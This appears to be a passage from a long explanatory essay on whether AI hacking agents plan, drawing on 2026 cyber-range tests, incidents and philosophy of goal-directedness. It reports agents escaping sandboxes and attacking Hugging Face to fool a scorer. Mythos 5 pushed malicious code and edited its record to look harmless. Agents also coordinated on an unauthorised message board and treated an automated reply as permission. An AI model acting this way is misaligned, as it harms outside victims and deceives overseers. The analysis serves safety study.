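To be useful, a habit of this kind would still have to include choosing well what to test. A network with no planted route allows far more experiments than any agent could run. If the models had chosen among them without regard to the goal, they probably would not have succeeded in all 23 completed runs.

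The simplest reading is that the models used at least many of their experiments' results to choose later actions. They may have written down hypotheses mainly because such passages are common in their training text, but a hypothesis that had no effect on later actions would not have helped them break in, and according to AISI, familiar techniques alone were not enough. AISI could test this reading by replaying a run with one experiment's result changed and checking whether the model then acted differently.

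None of this shows whether a model held a plan internally before it wrote anything. An agent that writes down a guess, tests it and reads the result needs to look ahead only as far as the test, and the traveller from Trento to Canberra plans in the same way. Several hundred such cycles could produce an attack that no single prediction had covered.

### The head start and the missing defenders

The result depends on several conditions, one of which was a mistake in the setup that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started like an intruder who already has a foothold inside the network. Thesis9 reports that in the next version, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

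Because of the fault, Zero Energy provides little evidence about whether models can break into a network from outside. The absence of a planted route is also slightly less impressive, because AISI had accidentally made part of the route easier. Real networks contain such mistakes too, and intruders look for them. The models then had to find the rest of the route through systems the designers believed were secure.

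A more important limitation is that no person or AI system was watching for signs of an attack and responding to them, although automated security software was running on the machines. Nobody can tell from these runs whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or caused serious damage.

Defenders would increase the planning an attack requires, because trial and error is a much poorer substitute for foresight when a mistake can end the attack. In the earlier example of 32 choices with five options each, an agent without foresight makes about 64 wrong tries. Without defenders, these only take time. If each wrong try has a 2% chance of alerting somebody who then ends the attack, the agent gets through unnoticed only about 27% of the time. An agent that makes half as many wrong tries gets through about 52% of the time.

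For the same reason, success on an unmonitored network is weaker evidence of planning than success on a monitored one would be. After Mythos Preview's results in April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy is better protected than the earlier ranges but does not yet have these defenses.

Some other conditions made the network easier to attack than many real ones. Zorz reports that AISI had to switch off a standard security feature because it did not work properly in the simulation, and that the network ran software without the latest updates. The goal was also narrow, since the models only had to gain control, not use it.

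The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that accumulates in a large organisation. An intruder had less to search through but also fewer weak points to find. The models had no internet access, so they had to rely on their training and on what they found on the network.

AISI thinks the result probably understates what the models can do, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human expert working alongside the models might improve performance. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

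### Separate skills and long scenarios

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra completed it 11 times out of 11, so it would help to know what had changed between them. The security company Irregular tested both models, in work with OpenAI, on short tasks as well as long ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
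| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and using weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

CyScenarioBench consists of ten multi-stage attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at two of the three kinds of short task, but it succeeded in only about a quarter of its attempts at the long scenarios. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled that rate and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. It seems to be better at combining skills that both models had.

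But a small improvement in reliability could produce the same pattern. If an attack had ten steps and no chance to recover from a mistake, a model that got each step right 88% of the time would succeed about 28% of the time. At 95% per step, it would succeed about 60% of the time. The short tasks are too easy to rule this out. A model that scores 94% on them has little room to improve, so any advantage GPT-6 Astra has on harder steps would not show up in the scores.

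The FrontierCyber results show that GPT-6 Astra was better at individual hard steps as well as at long scenarios. In that test, models try to break real, current software and devices with no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had not found, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is reporting them to the makers. The scores do not show how much each of the two strengths contributed to GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy.

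Irregular's difficulty ratings were a poor guide to which challenges the models could solve. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges rated easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite". If experts cannot reliably predict which tasks a model will fail, estimates based on how long a person would need, such as AISI's 14 and 20 hours, may mislead in the same way.

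The two models scored almost the same on evading detection, the skill an attack on a monitored network would need most. Zero Energy tested this skill less than any other. A success rate of about half on short tasks can't be converted into a probability of staying hidden for 15 or 40 hours. Still, the similar scores don't support the idea that GPT-6 Astra's advantage would carry over fully to a network with defenders.

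Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, and GPT-6 Astra completed it every time. Both statements can be true if they refer to different kinds of target. The target in FrontierCyber is a single real product, which its makers may have spent years securing. Zero Energy is a whole network, and however well its designers secured each part, an attacker needs to find only one way through its many parts and connections.

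### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its written policy for deciding when a model's abilities are dangerous enough to need special protection. Under this policy, a model reaches "Critical", the top level for hacking, if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a complete and novel attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

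The wording about a high-level goal comes close to describing planning, because the model has to devise the attack as well as carry it out. A model would not clearly qualify if it followed a list of stages from its scaffold or worked through software such as Incalmo, which combined small actions into ready-made steps. The strategy must also be novel, which excludes repeating a known attack. The threshold sets no requirement for how the model produces the strategy, so a next-token predictor could meet it, as could any other system.

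OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at "High", the level below Critical. While evaluating Astra before release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. In its document on GPT-6.2, published on 17 November, OpenAI stated that both models in that series met the threshold, according to Thesis9. AISI said that its results on Zero Energy supported the rating.

The Zero Energy runs support the rating on the description about devising an attack from a high-level goal. The models received an objective but no route to it, and AISI judged some of their methods to be original. Whether Zero Energy is a "hardened target" in OpenAI's sense is more open to dispute, because the models had a head start and nobody was watching the network. The runs do not test the other description, which is about finding flaws in many real-world systems. Irregular's results for GPT-6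 Astra count against the rating there, since most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and nobody could report a success against a fully hardened product. A model needs to satisfy only one of the two descriptions, so the rating can be right even if GPT-6 Astra falls short on the other.

OpenAI classified its own model, so the rating is not independent evidence. It is still more credible than a boast about capability would be, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to prefer a lower rating. The Critical level brings extra safeguards and restrictions on who may use the model.

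### From the ranges to real networks

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published, with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and even likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, given the standard of security the NCSC usually sees. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026), a Chinese news report, includes this assessment and the NCSC's advice that organisations redo any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

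Haigh's judgement goes beyond what AISI measured, but it is reasonable. Many organisations have weaker protection than Zero Energy, and some have nobody watching their networks at night or at weekends, when a 15-hour attack could run from start to finish. But none of these tests shows how an agent would do against a large bank with a full-time security team.

The NCSC was also concerned about how quickly such abilities will spread. 陈 reports an AISI estimate that openly downloadable models generally trail the strongest models by four to six months. On that basis, open models could match the Astra results during 2027, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

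AISI tested the Astra models with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on hacking help, and vets security professionals who want broader access. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how often the model refuses to help, and removing the safeguards did not give it a planning ability it otherwise lacked.

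In all of these tests, people chose the target and told the model to attack it. The safeguards also depend on a person making a request that the model can refuse. They offer less protection if an agent starts an attack while working on another task, as happened several times between July and October.

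## July to October 2026: attacks that nobody had asked for

On AISI's ranges, people told the model to take over a network and left it to find the steps. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported cases in which models attacked companies and people their instructions never mentioned. The models were supposed to be solving security puzzles, but attacked outsiders because that seemed like a way to finish. These cases are more direct evidence of goal-directedness than the range tests, because the models chose the intermediate aim themselves.

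The difference is smaller than it sounds because the models were already working on hacking tasks and only had to think of a new target. Companies also run so many of these tasks that even very rare behaviour will eventually turn up. In September, Anthropic reported four incidents of its own after searching roughly 481 million transcripts.

### The Hugging Face attack

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the model gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got out through previously unknown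 flaws in software on its internal network. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

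OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never took part. Those that did were usually stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The day after the disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the capability was foreseeable from earlier test results. Models had already found unknown flaws in real software, built working attacks from them and taken over AISI's simulated company network. Epoch AI's combined index of hacking ability also showed large jumps for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos models.

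This is convincing about what the models could do, although the relevant scores are easier to pick out after the event. It doesn't show that anyone should have expected the models to attack Hugging Face, which Epoch AI treats as a separate matter. The best warning about what the models might choose to do was a case Epoch AI mentions only briefly, in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge and the model tried to get into the systems that ran the test.

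### What the agents expected to gain

OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found a more complicated motive than stealing the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the hidden string for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the string, so they expected to fail if they had not used the intended flaw.

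So the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and tried to find information about it at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited getting access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and 89 cited finding solutions or records of earlier attempts.

In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind. The agents could have passed by submitting the strings they had computed, so the attack was unnecessary. That makes the attack unusually good evidence of planning, because only the result they expected can explain it. They expected the break-in to give them information that would help them fool the scorer and so pass. Their written reasoning supports this, and so does their behaviour, since hundreds of them kept working when a correct answer was already within reach.

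One of the main coordinating agents also assigned other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's network and the programs in its own test. When they found none, the coordinating agent seems to have stopped pursuing the attack. An agent that was only repeating a familiar sequence of steps would have had no reason to stop at that point.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read most of this material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers found errors in its analysis. Their counts of motives are therefore approximate.

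### AISI's incident

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the 19 are not independent pieces of evidence.

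In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches its target through software the target uses. Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

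Inventing a person helps solve a security challenge only because of what it makes possible later, so this behaviour also fits the definition of planning.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because Mythos 5 sometimes did the same thing even with the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

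Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 misunderstood its situation. It called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If it believed they were characters, it did not knowingly attack outsiders.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested that possibility for AISI. They took Mythos 5's history up to just before it submitted the malicious code, condensed it into a summary, as scaffolds do on long tasks, and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With each version, they either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the situation.

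After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often as before. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25.

Information about the victim thus changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions, whereas an explicit prohibition stopped it in most runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where their answers to the researchers indicated that a real person would be harmed. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

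These results do not show that Mythos 5 had the harm in mind when it attacked. Unlike the hacking task, a direct question makes a model consider harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model may have had the relevant information without using it, as agents in the earlier grid experiment often failed to use their stored information about the best move.

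When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was not. The most common one relied on a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. In another, the model took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task.

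Anthropic found a similar bias in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library and 15 systems installed it. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. In the incident itself, however, unambiguous evidence that Mythos 5 was on the real internet did make it stop.

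### A hundred simulated scenarios

AISI also wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common such attacks were. In each one, earlier attempts had failed and the model appeared to have internet access. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, used the challenges to test three OpenAI models in September, and Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models:

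| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
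| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |

The September figures differed slightly, at 29% for GPT-6 Astra, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly gave up on attacks that looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead.

In the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack in early testing, Souly and colleagues found that it asked for permission first in 82% of runs. The reply was always the same automated message telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The two older OpenAI models never asked. In the same ten scenarios, adding a sentence that ruled out everything not listed as in scope reduced complete attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

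These results may not predict what GPT-6 Astra would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that its surroundings were fabricated. It once miscounted a 64-character string as 63, though, and took the supposed error as a sign of fakery. The low rates for the newer Claude models are also uncertain, because those models often suspected that the challenge was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs.

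### Failures of security practice

Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, while the instructions told Claude it had no access.

There is a good case for blaming security practice. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and did not monitor the runs live. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents.

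Better isolation would have protected the victims, but poor isolation doesn't explain why the models tried to attack them. In AISI's simulations, eight models faced the same 100 challenges and their attack rates ranged from 0% to 60%, so differences between the models must account for most of that range. Anthropic withdrew its first account in September, after concluding that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers believed better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

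### Why the models attacked

If the models attacked because they thought everything was a test, they should have stopped once they were convinced otherwise. An internal Anthropic research model had decided that it was using a replica of the entire internet, and it did end its attack when it realised its mistake. But when Anthropic reran the episode from points in the transcript, the model usually kept attacking. AISI's replays are stronger evidence against this explanation, at least for Mythos 5. So is the Hugging Face attack, where Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the break-in was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The explanation remains plausible for GPT-6 Astra because it so often said that its surroundings were fake.

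Pursuit of the assigned goal explains more. The agents on the message board mostly had tasks that no model had solved, and they became more likely to take part as they spent more tokens on reasoning. Explicit limits also reduced attacks in AISI's experiments, which is what we would expect if a model treats the limits as part of its task. However, ExploitGym's instructions had told the agents to use only the intended flaw, so they were pursuing a pass, which is not quite the goal that OpenAI had set.

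Some agents gave up their own chance of passing by running experiments that could wreck their runs, so that they could send the others information about the scorer. Many thought they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose, but the goal of passing still doesn't explain why they helped. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official collaboration tool, and it thinks this cooperation carried over to situations where nobody had asked for it.

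That points to habits learned in reward training, and OpenAI found direct evidence of them. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but the interface had no option for this. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. Training strengthened everything that had led to success, including the unwanted takeover of the machine, as it had with the pointless detour in the earlier example.

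Anthropic's evidence is less clear. Its researchers found biased reasoning in some reward-training runs, but the bias did not become more common as training went on, and they could not identify a single cause. That finding concerns how Claude justified its attacks, so it does not rule out that Claude learned a habit of looking for forbidden routes.

An agent can act from habit and also pursue a goal. Reward training may have given agents a habit of quickly looking beyond their task when they got stuck, and they may then have planned what to do with what they found. Habit alone poorly explains why the coordinating agent stopped focusing on Hugging Face once it learned that the connection it was looking for was missing.

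The models may also have been playing the role of a hacker. The tests placed them in hacking competitions, and their training text presumably contains many stories about hackers who treat rules as obstacles. This could explain why Mythos 5 condemned an attack when questioned, as a careful assistant would, but carried it out when working, as a hacker would. Järviniemi and colleagues, whose results fit both explanations, suggest instead that the model's safety training may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions.

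OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. A change of role might explain the drop, but the models might also just be following instructions, since those instructions encourage them to stay within bounds.

During the Hugging Face attack, one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a restricted data set to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. A stereotypical hacker would be unlikely to have that scruple in the middle of a break-in. A better test of the role explanation would keep the challenge and the rules the same but describe the model as a cautious auditor instead of a competitor.

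## Philosophical tests of whether the behaviour is planning

A model that is playing a hacker and a model that has the goal of passing a test may issue exactly the same commands. Whether either is planning depends partly on what counts as planning, which philosophers disagree about. Some think a system is planning if treating it as having goals predicts its behaviour well. Others also require the right kind of internal process, or a lasting commitment. Most were writing about people, chess computers and imaginary machines, but their tests apply fairly easily to language-model agents.

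### Dennett's predictive test

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent could trace the physical events in its circuits or follow the instructions in its program. If both took too much work, the opponent could assume that the computer has information about the board and the goal of winning, and then work out the best move. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. He thought the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program.

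In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. He considered the objection that anything passes this test, even a lectern, which stays where it is just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. He replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the strategy gave us no new predictions. An earlier formulation of his, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), also requires this strategy, the intentional stance, to be the most efficient way to predict the system.

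Dennett illustrates the difference with a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. A human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking someone to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home with the boss, and predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating a vast number of events, including how the car slows at a junction to avoid a collision.

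If a hacking agent's objective is to control a network and its first route is closed, an observer can predict that it will look for another, even without being able to predict any of its commands. Predicting its behaviour from the fact that it is a next-token predictor would require computing the token probabilities, which means running the model. The label "next-token predictor" is accurate, but it gives an outsider almost no help in predicting what the agent will do next. A forum post, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, makes a similar point about conversation, arguing that thinking of a model as graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone prompt it.

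The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. An observer who assumed only that the agents wanted to pass their test would have expected them to submit the answers they had already computed. The attack becomes predictable once the observer also attributes to them the false belief that a scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. Dennett allows for false beliefs but requires an explanation of where each one came from, since otherwise an observer could invent beliefs to fit any behaviour. Here the explanation is that the agents had read a paper about the test and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

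The method gives a less stable result for Mythos 5. In AISI's replays, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and then attacked anyway. Dennett expected cases like this and argued that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have.

Dennett's test is too easy to be a test of planning, though. Even a thermostat passes to a small degree, since we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but it never does one thing in order to make another possible. Dennett's comparison between thermostats and richer systems suggests a stricter test, which is whether a system's internal state changes when its surroundings change, and whether it then acts effectively in the new ones. A system with many links to its surroundings does this, but a thermostat connected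 to a water tank will regulate the water just as well without registering the change.

The test also does not depend on whether the agent is conscious. Dennett wrote in 1971 that we can treat chess computers as having goals whether or not they are conscious. The same applies to an agent that plans an intrusion, and showing that it plans would not show that it understands or experiences anything.

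### What a chatbot wants

Philosophers call views like Dennett's interpretationism. On these views, patterns in a system's overall behaviour can be enough for it to have beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have these states. They stress that interpretationism differs from what most people assume about such states, because it does not require each belief to correspond to a particular neuron or other internal part, or the system to be intelligent or conscious.

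In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman consider which desires a model has. Saying that it wants to predict the next token is as uninformative as saying that the lectern wants to stay put, because it fits any text the model might produce. Saying that it wants to be helpful is more informative, since it implies that a chatbot will answer a question instead of adding more questions like it, as a base model might.

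If we assume the Hugging Face agents wanted to pass their test, we can predict most of what they did, but not that some would sacrifice their own runs to help others. An interpretationist would have to add a desire to cooperate, or accept that the agents' behaviour does not fit any simple set of goals. Each added desire makes the interpretation more complex, so the agents meet Dennett's standard less clearly than a chess computer does.

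An interpretationist also has to decide whether to interpret the model alone or the whole system it is part of. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents in a simulated town, one of which planned a Valentine's Day party. People had written goals into the agents' initial descriptions, and software passed each agent's goal to a planning module along with a summary of important events from its memory. *AI Wellbeing* describes the party planner as a good candidate for having beliefs and desires on an interpretationist view, but the candidate is the whole system of model, memory and software. Similarly, an interpretationist can say that Sonnet 4 together with Incalmo planned an attack on the simulated Equifax network without saying that Sonnet 4 could have planned it alone.

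Goldstein and Levinstein use a more demanding approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act, so behaviour that is easy to interpret as planning would not be enough.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made Dennett's test precise. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no idea what the mouse is doing would give each direction a probability of 0.5. One who assumes that it wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes would give the correct direction 0.8. The measure is how much the assumption improves the predictions:

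$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\Big)\Big]$$

π is the system's actual behaviour, dₜ is the action it takes in situation sₜ, and n is the number of actions available. π_β is an imaginary agent that pursues the goal U with reliability β and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses whichever β predicts best. For the mouse, the average log-probability rises from −0.69 to −0.50, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. So would one that always ran away from it, because the same goal predicts its behaviour perfectly in reverse.

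For a series of decisions, the imaginary agent chooses each action using a version of the "soft" Bellman equation that Blondel and colleagues used, so it accounts for what the action leads to later. A system scores zero if it acts at random or if its actions cannot affect the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simple agents in a grid with a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to four, agents that pursued it perfectly got lower scores for that goal. An easier goal leaves more ways to succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

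The score helps to compare attacks. If only one of five options leads to the goal, choosing it adds log 5 (about 1.61) to the score. If four of the five do, choosing one of them adds only log(5/4) (about 0.22). Taking over a network full of vulnerabilities is therefore much weaker evidence of goal-directedness than taking over a well-protected one such as Zero Energy, even if the agent succeeds every time on both.

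The measure only works if the goal concerns something other than the actions themselves. A system that always responds in the same way to the same input will get the maximum score if we assume its goal was to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. For a hacking agent, the goal would have to be a state of the network. Evaluators would also need to run other behaviours on the same network for comparison, so they could not calculate the score from a transcript alone. The calculation might be impractical on a network of realistic size.

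One of their theorems shows why a high score might not indicate planning. Suppose the agent can affect a database only by first gaining control of one particular server. The theorem implies that the agent's actions will look at least as goal-directed towards the server as towards the database. The score therefore cannot distinguish an agent that takes the server to reach the database from one that habitually takes servers. To tell them apart, an evaluator could remove the database or make it worthless. An agent that takes the server only to reach the database should then stop trying to take it. Psychologists use a similar method to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals and people.

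Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something different, namely how fully a model uses the abilities it has to pursue a goal that someone gives it:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

R is the result on a task. "Able" is the best result the model's abilities would allow, which the researchers estimated by testing each ability separately. For example, a task might be to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. If random choices average 15 cm, the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

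They tested eight models in March and April 2025, using blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. A model could measure a block any number of times and average the results. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the heights for a larger task than when finding a height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then built an inferior tower without doing so. No model clearly reached full goal-directedness on the tasks that required measuring. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

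The models handled disruption better. In one task, the software replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high, meaning they built towers about as well as their separate abilities allowed. In another test, a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that were more likely to rebuild also tended to score higher on the main tasks.

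These scores measure effort more than planning. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do badly because it cannot see how the parts of a task fit together, although in the logs the models nearly always had the right approach. The results also come from older models without scaffolds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not give up too soon. Everitt and colleagues warn that excessive goal-directedness is a precondition for an AI to use unsafe means to pursue a longer-term goal.

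### Block's lookup table

Dennett wrote in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) that any system that passes the predictive test is an intentional system "whatever its innards". The philosopher Ned Block had argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a system's internal workings matter.

Block imagined programmers listing every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, and storing the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine could discuss anything, but Block argued that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'.

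He compares it with a person, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that Jones can play. Similarly, when a hacking agent reproduces a published solution to a puzzle, its success is little or no evidence that it can solve such puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues' agent did answer some puzzles correctly without solving them.

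Block anticipated the objection that the list would be impossibly long. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and a conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible strings is 10<sup>1500</sup>, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

That reply works as an objection to a definition, but it doesn't make the lookup table a plausible account of real agents. Suppose a table holds one action for every situation in a 32-step attack, and the network can respond to each action in five ways. The table would need about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> entries. A model with a trillion parameters would have to fit more than 20 billion entries into each parameter, and real networks can respond in far more than five ways. If AISI had newly designed a network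 with no planted attack route, no existing table could have contained its solution.

A more realistic worry comes from a variation Block suggested, a machine with a small store of prepared conversations and a set of tricks. His example was a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to words such as "father". A hacking agent could combine memorised techniques with a few general rules, such as following up the latest discovery. One rule would then cover many situations, so the table's size would no longer be a problem, and the rules could work on an unfamiliar network. Such an agent would have trouble only when a useful step brings no immediate progress, as with many of the experiments that agents ran on Zero Energy.

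Block is right about planning, whether or not he is right about intelligence. Planning means choosing an action because of where it is expected to lead. That depends on how the choice was made, so behaviour can be evidence of planning but cannot be planning itself. In practice, Block and Dennett disagree less than it seems, because Dennett also thought that only a system with a rich internal organisation could keep passing his test as its surroundings changed.

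### Plans as commitments

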